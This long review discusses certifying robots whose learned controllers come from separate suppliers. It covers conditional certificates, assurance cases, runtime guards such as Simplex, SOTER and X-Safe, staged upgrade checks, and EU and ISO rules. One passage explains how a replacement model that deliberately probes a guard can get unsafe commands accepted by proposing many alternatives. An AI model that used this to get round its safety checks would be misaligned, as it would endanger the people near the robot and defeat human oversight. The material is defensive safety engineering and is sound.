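This is a worked design, not a field trial. The researchers also assume that the position and map data are safe enough to rely on, which would take considerable work to show.

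Farmers already use a related system. An industry scheme has provided certified communication between tractors and the machines they pull since 2019, according to OPE Plus' *AEF debuts new Tractor Implement Management landing page*. AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* explains that each product must pass a conformance test and meet safety standards before it receives a digital certificate. When a farmer first connects two machines, the machines check each other's certificates and exchange a key, which the pulled machine needs to control the tractor. This check appears simpler than the one in the research design, because a certificate is either valid or not, but the scheme shows that competing manufacturers can agree on such a system.

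A robot controller could use graded conditions in the same way. On startup, the arm would report its certified stopping time. The controller would allow movement near people at 0.25 m/s if that time was 0.15 seconds, at 0.20 m/s if it was 0.40 seconds, and not at all if the arm reported none.

Conditions can also change while a machine is running. *Overture*, an introduction to the method from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, proposes that when a factory regroups its machines, software first combine their certificates to see whether they could work together safely, and then install monitors that keep checking. *Live in ConSerts* presents a tool that generates the monitors automatically, and demonstrates it on robot-assisted manufacturing.

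The monitors can affect the safety calculation by adding delay. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Evaluation Time*, they smooth noise by taking a majority vote over recent readings. Suppose a monitor uses nine readings, 0.05 seconds apart. Its vote changes only at the fifth bad reading, 0.2 seconds after the first. If the arm's stop command had to wait for that vote, the hand could travel another 5 cm, for a total of 10.75 cm, and exceed its margin.

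### Modular assurance cases

The logical rules in a conditional certificate are only as good as the argument behind them. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes that each supplier write an assurance case for its own part and that the manufacturer then connect these cases. Adler and Klaes developed the proposal in ExamAI, a German project.

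One of their examples is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier claims that the report is always correct under stated assumptions. Some of these concern the input data, and the camera's supplier can guarantee them. No supplier can guarantee others, such as the assumption that a worker's warmth is visible to an infrared camera despite any clothing. Responsibility for that assumption passes to the manufacturer and finally to the factory, which may have to restrict what people wear. Writing the whole argument down is useful because few people would expect the choice of a camera to lead to such a restriction.

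Adler and Klaes also want to check after deployment whether the assumptions are true, for example by counting how often a supposedly rare situation occurs. This could reveal conditions that nobody thought of, but only if they affect something being measured.

The researchers presented the idea at a workshop to experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, who raised serious problems. Two auditors might judge the same assurance case differently, and there are no agreed criteria for accepting one. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit such a case. A supplier may also want to hide the internal details of its argument to protect trade secrets, which would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in it. The participants gave their opinions of the method but did not use it to certify a robot.

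### Contracts between a robot's programs

Luckcuck and colleagues tried contracts on an actual robot program, although in simulation. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, wrote contracts for a wheeled rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They grouped its software into four parts and checked each one differently:

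- They reviewed the code that estimates the rover's position, because the simulator's sensors had no noise and a test would have shown little.
- They tested the navigation software in 47 simulated trips.
- They used a model checker, which searches all the possible states of a program, on the software that decides where to go next.
- They proved by hand that the radiation software classifies readings correctly as green, orange or red.

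They then combined the contracts to show that correct inputs eventually lead to correct decisions. They also designed a second version of the decision software for the same rover, in a different programming language, and proved that it met the same contract. This is the clearest demonstration here of an exchangeable controller, but someone would still have to turn the verified design into a working ROS node.

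The navigation results are less reassuring. The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average and 43 cm away in the worst trip. Luckcuck and colleagues accepted the contract as met because they had set a tolerance of 25 cm. The average is within that tolerance, but the worst trip exceeded it. This may not matter for a mission that only needs a radiation reading near the target, but a contract meant to keep a robot away from people should be judged by the worst trip.

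The decision software revealed another weakness, which is that a formal proof doesn't help if the contract omits something its writers intended. The contract required an inspection after the rover reached each point, but the model checker's version of the inspection command didn't name the point, so a program could skip the inspection at point 4 and still pass by inspecting point 5. The researchers noticed this and checked a stronger property.

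Their rules are also too weak for the stopping example, because they establish only that a guarantee "eventually" holds, which would allow an arm to take ten seconds to stop. The rules also exclude circular contracts, so they would need an extension to cover a controller and body whose guarantees depend on each other. While the robot runs, automatically generated monitors check the guarantees but not the assumptions. If the floor is wetter than the contract allows, a monitor may report a broken guarantee without showing that the floor was the cause.

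### What a learned controller can guarantee

A neural network could meet both of the controller's numerical guarantees in the stopping example. A simple runtime guard, written in a few lines of ordinary code, can cap every commanded speed at 0.25 m/s, and engineers can limit the network's response time. The difficult part is the phrase "near people", because the limits apply only once something has recognised a person.

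*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) explains why such conditions are hard to formalise. A goal like "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous for a proof, and a single pixel carries no information about harm. The paper recommends writing contracts at a level between the two, such as a list of objects with their positions, relations and uncertainties. It is a research agenda and doesn't test this on a robot.

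Even "a person is detected" is too vague to check. A usable version might read: "If at least half of a standing adult is visible within 3 metres, in normal indoor lighting, the adult appears in the list of objects within 0.2 seconds, with a position error of at most 10 cm." A laboratory could test this condition, but it doesn't cover a child, someone lying on the floor or a hand reaching out from behind a shelf. The robot also can't check the condition during operation, because if its camera software misses a person, the robot has no record that the person was there.

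An independent distance sensor avoids part of the problem. The contract could then refer to any object closer than one metre, which the sensor can detect without recognising people. The robot would also stop for trolleys and cardboard boxes, so the integrator would accept slower work in exchange for a condition it can check.

Engineers can also start from the robot's body and calculate the weakest assumption about the network's output under which the whole machine stays safe, then test whether the network meets it. In a simple case, this calculation needs only arithmetic. Corina Păsăreanu, who co-wrote the agenda, is among the researchers who have developed ways to derive such assumptions automatically.

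Suppose the hospital base drives at 1 m/s towards someone standing still. Its camera can see the person from 2 metres away and takes ten images per second, and the base needs 0.5 metres to react and stop. That leaves 1.5 metres, or at least 15 images, to recognise the person. The base is therefore safe in this situation if the network never misses the person 15 times in a row. A heavier base that needs 1.2 metres has only eight images. A network that sometimes misses ten in a row would be good enough for the lighter base but not for the heavier one. The supplier could measure the longest run of misses before it had any customers. Each integrator could then compare that number with the number of images its own robot's stopping distance allows, provided that its camera gave images similar to those in the supplier's tests.

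No test can show that a network will *never* miss 15 images, so a realistic guarantee has to be a probability. Under a *probabilistic contract*, G holds with probability of at least 1 − ε whenever A holds. If A depends on another part that fails with probability δ, then:

probability that G fails ≤ δ + ε

This bound holds even if the two failures are related. If the network recognises people in time in 99.9% of encounters and the brakes work in 99.99%, at most 0.11% of encounters go wrong.

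Multiplying the miss rates for single images gives the probability of missing a person in several images in a row only if the misses are independent. In that case, a network that misses a person in 10% of images would miss them in 15 in a row only once in 10¹⁵ encounters. But if one visitor in a thousand wears clothing that the network never recognises, the rate of missing a person in every image is at least one in a thousand, however many images the camera takes.

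Adler and Klaes estimate that neural networks make errors on common classification tasks between one time in ten and one in a thousand, even after many measures to reduce the rate. The strictest level of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. The comparison is rough, because the standard applies those targets to random hardware faults and not to software, and one misread image need not cause an accident. Still, it suggests that a supplier relying on the network alone will struggle to offer a strong guarantee about recognising people.

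### Describing a body in machine-readable form

A controller can check its own conditions only if the body's maker supplies a description that software can read. Schneider and colleagues propose a *digital dependability identity* for every component, which would contain the component's safety requirements, the argument and evidence that it meets them, and how its faults spread. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) describes the standard format for assurance cases on which this work is based.

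A robot controller needs more physical detail than these general formats require. Together with the failures in earlier sections, the examples here suggest at least the following entries:

| Entry | Example for the factory arm |
|---|---|
| Identity | Model, gripper and software versions |
| Geometry and mass | Position, axis and limits of each joint; weight of each segment |
| Sensors | Camera position and angle, frame rate, delay and calibration error |
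| Movement | Delay and overshoot at each permitted load and speed |
| Stopping | Time and distance from each speed, load and arm position |
| Built-in limits | Speed and force caps that the controller can't override |
| Shared resources | Computers, networks and power supplies, and how they enforce partitioning |
| Physical coupling | Other devices that move the same structure; tipping limits |
| Behaviour after faults | Brakes close if power fails, and the arm holds its position |
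| Evidence | Who measured each value, how, with what error and when |

Several of these entries have to be tables or formulas, because separate limits miss dangerous combinations such as a long delay with strong motors. The stopping entry has to cover combinations of load and speed, because an arm that stops quickly when empty may not when fully loaded.

The companies also have to mean the same thing by each term. Suppose the arm's maker measures its 0.15-second stopping time from when the brakes engage, while the controller's supplier measures it from the stop command. If the brakes take 0.18 seconds to engage, the real stopping time is 0.33 seconds and the hand can travel 10.25 cm. Software comparing the two files would find the required number and approve an unsafe arm. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* therefore proposes that standards bodies define a common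 vocabulary before anyone writes certificates.

Even a correct description becomes outdated. Brakes wear, people knock cameras out of line, and a repair may replace a motor with a stronger one. Schneider and colleagues want manufacturers to maintain the identity throughout a component's life. For the arm, the file could give each safety measurement an expiry date. Once the stopping time had expired, the controller would not move near people until someone measured it again.

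## Guarding a controller and replacing it

A supplier can guarantee little about how a neural network controller will behave in an unfamiliar robot, but such guarantees may be unnecessary if a simpler component can overrule the controller. Engineers can place this component, a *runtime guard*, between the controller and the motors and base the safety argument on the guard. The controller would then need less certification, and a supplier could replace it more often.

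### A safe controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is called *Simplex*. On the hospital base, it might have these four parts:

- The *advanced controller* is the learned model that normally drives.
- The *safe controller* is a short program that can only brake in a straight line.
- The *monitor* measures the speed of the base and the distance to the nearest object.
- The *switching rule* determines when the safe controller takes over and when the learned model may resume.

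*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems while they run, so replacing controllers was part of the idea from the start. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on this design because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

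Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned the design into a programming language for robots and proved when it works. Let S be the region of safe states and Δ the interval between the monitor's checks. The robot never leaves S if it starts under the safe controller inside S and the following conditions hold:

1. From every state in S, the safe controller keeps the robot in S for as long as it runs.
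2. The monitor and both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds.
3. The safe controller takes over if any possible commands could move the robot out of S within 2Δ.
4. The advanced controller resumes only in a smaller region, from which no commands could move the robot out of S within 2Δ.

The rule uses a lookahead of 2Δ because one interval may pass before the next check and another before the safe controller runs. The only information the proof requires about the advanced controller is the range of commands it can send, such as its top speed, so the proof holds even if the controller is a neural network or a program full of bugs. The proof also assumes that the robot's measurements of its own position and speed are accurate within stated bounds.

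Desai and colleagues tried this on a surveillance drone with three guards. The first protected flight control, and the second protected the route planner, in which the researchers had planted bugs. The third landed the drone when its battery ran low. The drone flew a short course in 10 seconds using only the advanced flight controller, which could cause collisions, and in 24 seconds using only the safe one. It took 14 seconds when the guard switched between them.

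The researchers then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 km, in a city without wind or moving obstacles. The safe controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers flew more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch but the computer had not run the safe controller soon enough, which broke the second condition. Desai and colleagues believe an operating system with guaranteed timing could prevent these crashes. They also flew real drones but give these totals only for the simulation.

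### Why each body needs its own guard

The computer that ran the safe controller too late is part of the drone's body, and most of the other facts in the proof also depend on the body. For the hospital base, a state is safe if the base can still brake before it reaches the nearest object. The safe controller therefore has to take over at this distance:

d = v²/(2a) + 2Δ·v + e

Here v is the top speed, a is how quickly the base slows when it brakes, and e is the largest error of the distance sensor. With v = 1 m/s, a = 2 m/s², Δ = 0.1 s and e = 0.05 m, the distance is 0.5 metres. If another maker installs the same guard in a heavier base that brakes at only 1 m/s², that base needs 0.75 metres. If nobody changes the setting from 0.5 metres, the base could hit a person at about 0.7 m/s, even though the guard's software has no bug.

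The supplier could certify the formula and its software implementation once, but each machine needs its own evidence for the four numbers and for the claim that the safe controller stops it.

Newer guards for robot arms divide in the same way. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to carry over between arms. The guard samples 1,024 joint positions near the current one and uses a simulator to find those in which the arm would hit itself or an object. It shrinks the region around the current position to exclude these, until a statistical test indicates that at most 2% of the remaining region would involve a collision. It then shortens the policy's next movement to stay inside that region. If it can't find such a region in time, it moves the arm towards the middle of the best one found so far.

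The researchers tested the guard on a simulated Franka arm and a real xArm7. They put an obstacle in the usual path of the xArm7's policy, which had trained without one. The unguarded arm hit something in all 25 runs, though it still completed the task in 52% of them. With the guard, it hit nothing in 25 runs and completed the task in 44% of them. Successful runs took 97 seconds on average, compared with 54 without the guard. The 25 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 11%, by the same calculation as for the hospital base's clean test record.

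The guard needed no retraining for the second arm, but it needed a geometric description of each arm and a model of the objects around the arm. If the description gave the wrong forearm length, the guard could allow a movement that ended in a collision. So although the method is reusable, an assessor would still have to check each installation.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a guard for VLAs. It maps the occupied space around the arm and calculates a value h that is zero at the surface of an obstacle and positive in free space. For many points on the arm and on any object it holds, the guard adjusts the commands so that:

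dh/dt ≥ −c·h

The constant c determines how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. If h were the distance and c were 2 per second, a point on the arm 50 cm from an obstacle could approach at 1 m/s, but a point 5 cm away could approach at only 0.1 m/s. The permitted speed falls to zero before contact.

In simulation, the guard raised π0.5's share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% and its task success rate from 49.1% to 55.5%. When the researchers left the held object out of the calculation, only 76.7% of episodes were free of collisions, so a guard that models the arm but not its load misses many collisions. They also showed the guard working on a real Franka arm while a person repeatedly reached into its workspace.

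The guarantee depends on the arm moving at the commanded speed, the sensors detecting every obstacle and the held object not slipping. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions, some caused by the simulator. The real arm's guard also had to ignore the object the arm was meant to pick up. A learned detector drew a box around that object, and the guard removed the box from its map. If someone's hand were inside the box, the guard might not protect it, so an assessor would have to examine the detector too.

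Better software can't compensate for sensors that miss the relevant difference. Suppose the hospital base may drive at 1 m/s on a dry floor but must go slower on a wet one. Let α be the probability that the guard allows full speed on a wet floor, and β the probability that it refuses full speed on a dry one. Let δ measure how well the sensor readings distinguish the two floors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that:

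α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the camera can't see a thin film of water, δ is 0. A guard that wrongly allows full speed on at most 1% of wet floors must then refuse full speed on at least 99% of dry ones. The integrator could add a better sensor, run the base slowly everywhere, or keep it away from wet floors.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

Many guards stop the robot as a last resort. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), for example, changes a VLA's commands as little as possible and triggers an emergency stop if it finds no safe alternative. Stopping usually suits an arm fixed to a bench, but it can keep the arm from finishing its task. When Beaudin and colleagues had their guard stop the arm instead of making it retreat, task success in simulation fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

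A humanoid that freezes in mid-step may fall, so freezing does not meet the first of Desai and colleagues' conditions. A simple model treats the robot as a weight balanced on a leg. To come to rest without another step, the robot needs its feet to reach at least this far ahead of its centre of mass:

distance = v·√(h/g)

Here v is its forward speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s with a centre of mass 0.9 m high, the distance is about 30 cm. If the toes reach only 12 cm ahead, the robot can stop without taking a step only below about 0.4 m/s. At higher speeds, the safe controller has to choose where to put the next foot, and the monitor has to confirm that the place is free.

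The safe controller for a humanoid is therefore a walking controller, which may also be a neural network. Someone has to certify it on that robot, including with the heaviest box the robot may carry, so even with a guard, the hardest part of the problem remains, now in the safe controller. The maker could simplify the safe controller by keeping the robot below 0.4 m/s near people.

A stop that is safe for one part of a machine can also endanger the whole. If the guard on the hospital base brakes hard to avoid a person while the arm is extended, the machine may tip over onto them. The guards on the arm and the base would have to coordinate, which Desai and colleagues left to future work. Wan and colleagues' proof covers only a single guard.

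### Hazards that speed and distance do not reveal

Suppose a patient asks a robot for a drink and it pours bleach into a cup. The hand moves slowly, hits nothing and spills nothing. A guard that checks only speed and distance would allow every movement. Beaudin and colleagues say that even preventing spills needs further work, and pouring bleach is harder to detect than a spill because the same movements would be correct for pouring water.

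Changing what a guard counts as unsafe usually means redesigning or retraining it, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026). The paper investigates a guard that accepts a constraint in plain language. A learned critic estimates whether the next action would satisfy the constraint, and a learned backup policy takes over when the critic predicts a violation. A hospital might use such a guard to forbid pouring cleaning products into cups.

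But this guard is also a learned system, and the argument for a guard depended on it being simpler than the controller. An integrator could use it alongside a guard on speed and distance, without relying on it in the safety case until tests on the actual robot showed how often it missed a violation. The supplier would still have to test the main model's judgement, since Sun and colleagues found that refusals in chat did not reliably carry over to a robot.

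### Monitoring the assumptions of use

A guard designed for good brakes becomes unsafe as the brakes wear out. The robot can check some of its assumptions of use while it works:

| Assumption | What the robot can measure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The base brakes at 2 m/s² or more | Deceleration in a braking test | Lower the top speed |
| Camera images are at most 0.1 s old | Time stamp on each image | Slow down or stop |
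| Nobody has moved the camera | Where the hand appears, compared with the joint sensors | Stop work near people until someone recalibrates it |
| The arm follows its speed commands | Commanded and measured joint speeds | Hand control to the safe controller |
| The base stays in its approved area | Position on the map | Turn back at the boundary |

Gentle everyday stops don't show how hard the base can brake, so it might need a full braking test each morning in an empty corridor. Suppose the measured deceleration drops from 2 to 1.5 m/s². The formula then gives a switching distance of about 0.58 metres at full speed. Lowering the top speed to 0.9 m/s would bring that back to 0.5 metres, and the base could keep working until someone repaired the brakes.

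The response must be safe for the robot's body. For example, stopping because a camera image is old would suit the base but not a walking humanoid. It also helps if the measurement comes from a sensor the controller doesn't use.

Some assumptions can't be checked this way. If the robot's sensors can't detect a glass door, their readings won't show that it is missing from the map. Counting how often the guard intervenes may provide indirect evidence that an assumption has failed. If the safe controller normally takes over once a day and then takes over ten times in one day, the building, the robot's body or the learned model has probably changed.

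### Replacing the model behind the guard

Wan and colleagues prove that a supplier can replace the learned model without changing the calculated limit on the probability of a safety violation. This holds even if the new model deliberately looks for weaknesses in the guard. The proof requires that:

- The method for estimating the robot's state, the calculation of permitted commands and the safe controller all stay the same.
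- Every command passes through the guard.
- Nothing the model reports can weaken the check. A guard that skipped its calculation whenever the model reported high confidence would fail this condition.

A common kind of guard doesn't qualify. Suppose it tests one proposed command at a time and wrongly accepts 5% of the dangerous ones. If the model proposes another command after each rejection, the probability of accepting at least one of k dangerous proposals is:

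1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

Assuming the guard's errors are independent, this is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. A new model that tries more alternatives would therefore make the robot less safe, even with the same guard. Wan and colleagues solve this by calculating the whole set of safe commands first and accepting a proposal only if it belongs to that set, so the number of attempts makes no difference.

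The proof covers only the hazards that the guard checks. A new model behind the same guard could still pour bleach into a cup, or make so many bad proposals that the base keeps braking. A supplier therefore needs a way to test new versions before they take control.

### A procedure for upgrades

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose four checks that compare a new version with the old one:

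- *Interface*: Can the rest of the robot's software still call it and use its outputs?
- *Policy*: Do the robot's operating rules cover everything it may do? (A "policy" here is a written rule, not a learned controller.)
- *Behaviour*: Does it fail, retry or come close to breaking a rule more often?
- *Recovery*: Can the robot still recognise its failures, stop it safely and return to the old version?

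In their example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips a check of the object's alignment. The force stays below the robot's limit, so a runtime guard would not detect a problem. But the rate of abnormal events rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for returning to the old version depended on the alignment check.

The checks are part of a longer procedure:

1. The robot's software registers the new version without letting it control anything.
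2. It runs the four checks.
3. It tests the version in a *sandbox*, an isolated simulation with added noise and delays.
4. In *shadow running*, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one and calculates commands, but only the old one moves the robot.
5. The new version takes control if the results meet set thresholds, which are stricter for robots that share a space with people.
6. The software monitors it for changes in behaviour.
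7. If it gets worse, the software restores the old version and records what happened.

Shadow running tests the new version in real conditions at little risk, but the test is open-loop. If the new version would slowly steer the robot towards a wall, shadow running might show only a series of small differences between the two versions' outputs, because the old version keeps the robot on course.

The procedure extends *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), in which the same group divides a robot's abilities into installable skills and enforces the rules in separate software. For robots that use one large model instead of separate skills, the researchers would apply the four checks to each new version of the whole model.

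They tested the procedure on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. Some of the upgrades were good, and others had deliberate faults. The table gives results from the last of six rounds, averaged over 15 runs with different random conditions. An activation counts as unsafe if the new version led to unsafe behaviour once it was in control.

| | Task success | Unsafe activations | Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule |
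|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Plain replacement | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Checked procedure | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The checked procedure had no unsafe activations in any round, a statistically significant advantage over plain replacement (p = 0.003). The difference in task success between the two was not significant (p = 0.094). Under plain replacement, unsafe activations reached 100% in the fourth round, so the figure for any one round seems to depend heavily on which faulty versions came up, and the 60% is not a reliable forecast for real upgrades.

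The table doesn't support Qin and colleagues' claim that their procedure preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. With the procedure, task success was only 1.9 points higher than with no upgrades, compared with 7.4 points for plain replacement, and even the 1.9 points could be chance. Leaving the old software in place was just as safe by this measure. The experiment is stronger evidence that the checks can stop bad upgrades than that they preserve the benefits of good ones.

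The later stages mattered because the first screening missed 6 of the 24 faulty versions in each run. Loosening its thresholds by 10% reduced the share it caught from 75% to 37.5%. The sandbox exposed 60% of the problems found before activation, and shadow running exposed the other 40%, including every case in which a skill kept retrying under live timing.

The researchers also disturbed new versions after activation, for example by adding sensor noise or slowing the motors. Returning to the old version worked in 79.8% of cases according to the paper's summary and 79.6% according to its detailed results. About one attempt in five failed, even under conditions that favoured success. The simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, but a real robot may be holding a tray over someone's lap when the old version takes over.

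Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. They designed the faults themselves, and most matched one of the four checks. A fault that arises by accident in training may match none of the checks. They also built the procedure and the test, and used no physical robot. The results are a good reason to try the procedure on real machines, but an assessor couldn't use the zero in the table as an estimate of risk.

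### Which changes should reopen which evidence

A certificate for a guarded robot could state what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change would require reviewing only the evidence it affects. The FAA's rule, under which any change to a component ends its acceptance, is simpler but would be expensive for a model with a new version every two months.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can usually stand |
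|---|---|---|
| New weights | Task tests in each body; tests for hazards outside the guard; the upgrade procedure | Braking and sensor measurements; proof of the guard |
| Sensor moved or replaced | Controller tests; if the guard uses the sensor, its range, delay and error | Braking measurements |
| New gripper | Shape, weight and force limits; stopping tests under load; controller tests with the gripper | Timing of the guard's computer; sensor tests, if the gripper doesn't block the view |
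| New site | Braking on its floors; tests of new or more common situations; local hazards | Measurements of the body that don't depend on the floor |

Replacing a controller's weights preserves more of the existing evidence than other kinds of replacement, but only if the guard meets Wan and colleagues' conditions. Without such a guard, the safety case depends on the model's own behaviour, so most of it has to be redone. The same applies when an integrator fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

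A sensor change can affect both the controller and the guard. If the integrator moves a camera that only the learned policy uses, the evidence for the guard remains valid, but the policy may perform much worse, as Xu and colleagues' policy did when the camera changed. If the guard also uses the camera, the integrator has to measure its blind spots again and recalculate the switching distance.

A gripper that is 10 cm longer can hit things the old one would have missed, and a heavier one can lengthen the arm's stopping distance. The supplier's records of the model's training remain valid but don't cover either effect. At a new site, the integrator needs extra test runs only for situations that are new or more common there.

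Changes in settings need the same treatment as changes in parts. If the hospital raises the top speed of its base from 1 to 1.5 m/s, the switching distance grows from 0.5 to about 0.91 metres. The guard's old switching distance is then no longer safe, even though the weights, sensors, gripper and site have not changed.

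## Who can approve the controller and who answers for it

Someone has to judge whether this evidence is good enough, and someone has to pay if the robot injures a person anyway. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will govern the approval of most robots in Europe. Its rules for a learned safety device differ greatly from its rules for a learned controller.

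### Safety components that use machine learning

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For six higher-risk categories, the Regulation requires an examination by a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Two of the six involve machine learning:

- Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.
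- Point 6 covers machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has placed those systems on the market independently. The outside examination then concerns only those systems.

Suppose the hospital base relies on a neural network that detects people and applies the brakes. If the base maker trained the network, point 6 applies, and a notified body has to examine the network as part of the base. If a supplier sells the detector as a separate product, point 5 applies, and the notified body examines the detector. The base maker can then buy the detector and, unless another category applies, assess the rest of the machine itself. This saves the maker more work than an FAA acceptance letter does, because no outside body has to approve the finished machine.

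The supplier can choose whether the notified body examines a representative design, checks a single unit, or approves and monitors the supplier's whole quality system. The last option comes close to a process claim.

The base maker still has to assess the risks of the complete machine, including foreseeable misuse and interactions between machines that work together. It must write the instructions, keep the technical file for at least ten years and sign the declaration that makes it responsible for compliance. But no outsider has to check whether the base's brakes are strong enough to make up for the detector's delay. Approving the controller separately therefore removes the outside check on integration, where several of the accidents described earlier began.

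It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it is sold, as most do. Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, argues that it does, because training has already produced the unpredictable behaviour that worries regulators. The Regulation's safety requirements suggest a narrower meaning, since they refer to the "intended evolution" of behaviour over a machine's life. Under the narrower reading, the frozen detector would probably belong to another category, protective devices that detect people. Its supplier could assess it without a notified body only by following *harmonised standards*, European standards that carry a presumption of conformity with the law. If no such standard fully covers neural networks, the supplier needs a notified body under either reading.

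### Why most controllers fall outside these rules

Legally, a safety component must serve a safety function, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A VLA that decides how an arm moves meets neither condition, so the law provides no separate approval for it. A runtime guard for the VLA could meet both conditions and be approved separately if it is sold separately.

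A supplier could change this by selling its model's ability to stop for people as a safety function. Google DeepMind warns that this ability is not a safety-rated system, which probably keeps its models out of the category.

The Machinery Regulation also covers *partly completed machinery*, an assembly that can't yet perform a specific application. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and declares that it meets the relevant safety requirements, except those that can be met only at installation. This resembles a conditional claim, but software alone is probably not an "assembly". A humanoid body sold without a model may qualify, in which case the integrator that adds the model becomes the manufacturer of the finished robot. But if the body lacks only the software for an application its maker intended, it already counts as complete machinery, and its maker has the manufacturer's duties.

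Replacing the model later can also create a new manufacturer. If a hospital installs another company's controller, it takes on the manufacturer's duties when three conditions hold:

1. The original manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned the change.
2. The change creates a new hazard or increases a risk.
3. The machine then needs new protective devices that alter its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

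A new model that behaves worse, but within what the existing guard can handle, might therefore not count.

Authorities can demand a manufacturer's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and a neural network's weights hardly fit that definition. "Programming logic" probably doesn't include the training data either, so a robot maker might have nothing useful to hand over.

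### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As adopted in 2024, it makes a product's manufacturer responsible for high-risk AI that is a safety component of the product and is sold with it under the manufacturer's name. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the responsible company the information and technical access it needs.

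In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the new articles. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and incident reporting. A manufacturer should then need no separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks.

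According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules for AI in other products, such as toys and lifts, also start on 2 August 2028. The start date in the 2024 text was 2 August 2027. High-risk AI in areas such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

So the Machinery Regulation may apply for more than 18 months without the new AI requirements. Meanwhile, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once these exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until then, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

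Two gaps may remain after 2028. The Commission does not have to carry over the rule on written agreements between suppliers and manufacturers, so a robot maker may have to negotiate for the information it needs. (Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to provide documentation to companies that build on their models.) The new requirements also cover only high-risk AI. Under the 2024 text, a safety component can be a part whose failure endangers people, but AI used as a safety component is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A robot with a learned controller and a conventional guard usually wouldn't need one.

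### How robot standards divide the work

The main standard for industrial robots has two parts. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers the robot, and ISO 10218-2:2025 covers the application, which includes the gripper, workpiece, surrounding equipment and how an integrator combines them. The maker of the factory arm would follow the first part, and the company that installs it beside a conveyor would follow the second. Neither part provides for certifying a separately supplied controller on its own.

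ISO plans the same division for industrial mobile robots, with a first part on the robot and a later part on integration. The draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access. The hospital base would probably fall outside that definition in any corridor open to visitors.

That draft also excludes robots that have to balance actively, which will get their own standard, ISO 25785-1. According to ISO, the new standard covers industrial robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, with a wider consultation and final approval to come. A project to adopt it as a European standard began in January. The German standards institute DIN lists hazards it doesn't cover, including those involving special hygiene requirements and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. The standard is meant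 for robots such as warehouse humanoids, but their makers can't yet claim to meet a finished version.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months, but judges the safety standards far from ready. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

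The first international standard for legged robots, released in September, measures performance. 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reports that it tests how well a robot handles stairs, slopes and obstacles, perceives its surroundings and makes decisions. A buyer could use the results to compare two humanoids, but a robot that climbs stairs well may still be unsafe, for example if it falls on someone.

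China has gone further with six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) interviews one of the people behind them, who says that common interfaces should spare parts makers from studying every robot separately. Some of the numbers would be useful in a contract between a controller and a body:

| Property | Requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|
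| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 per second |
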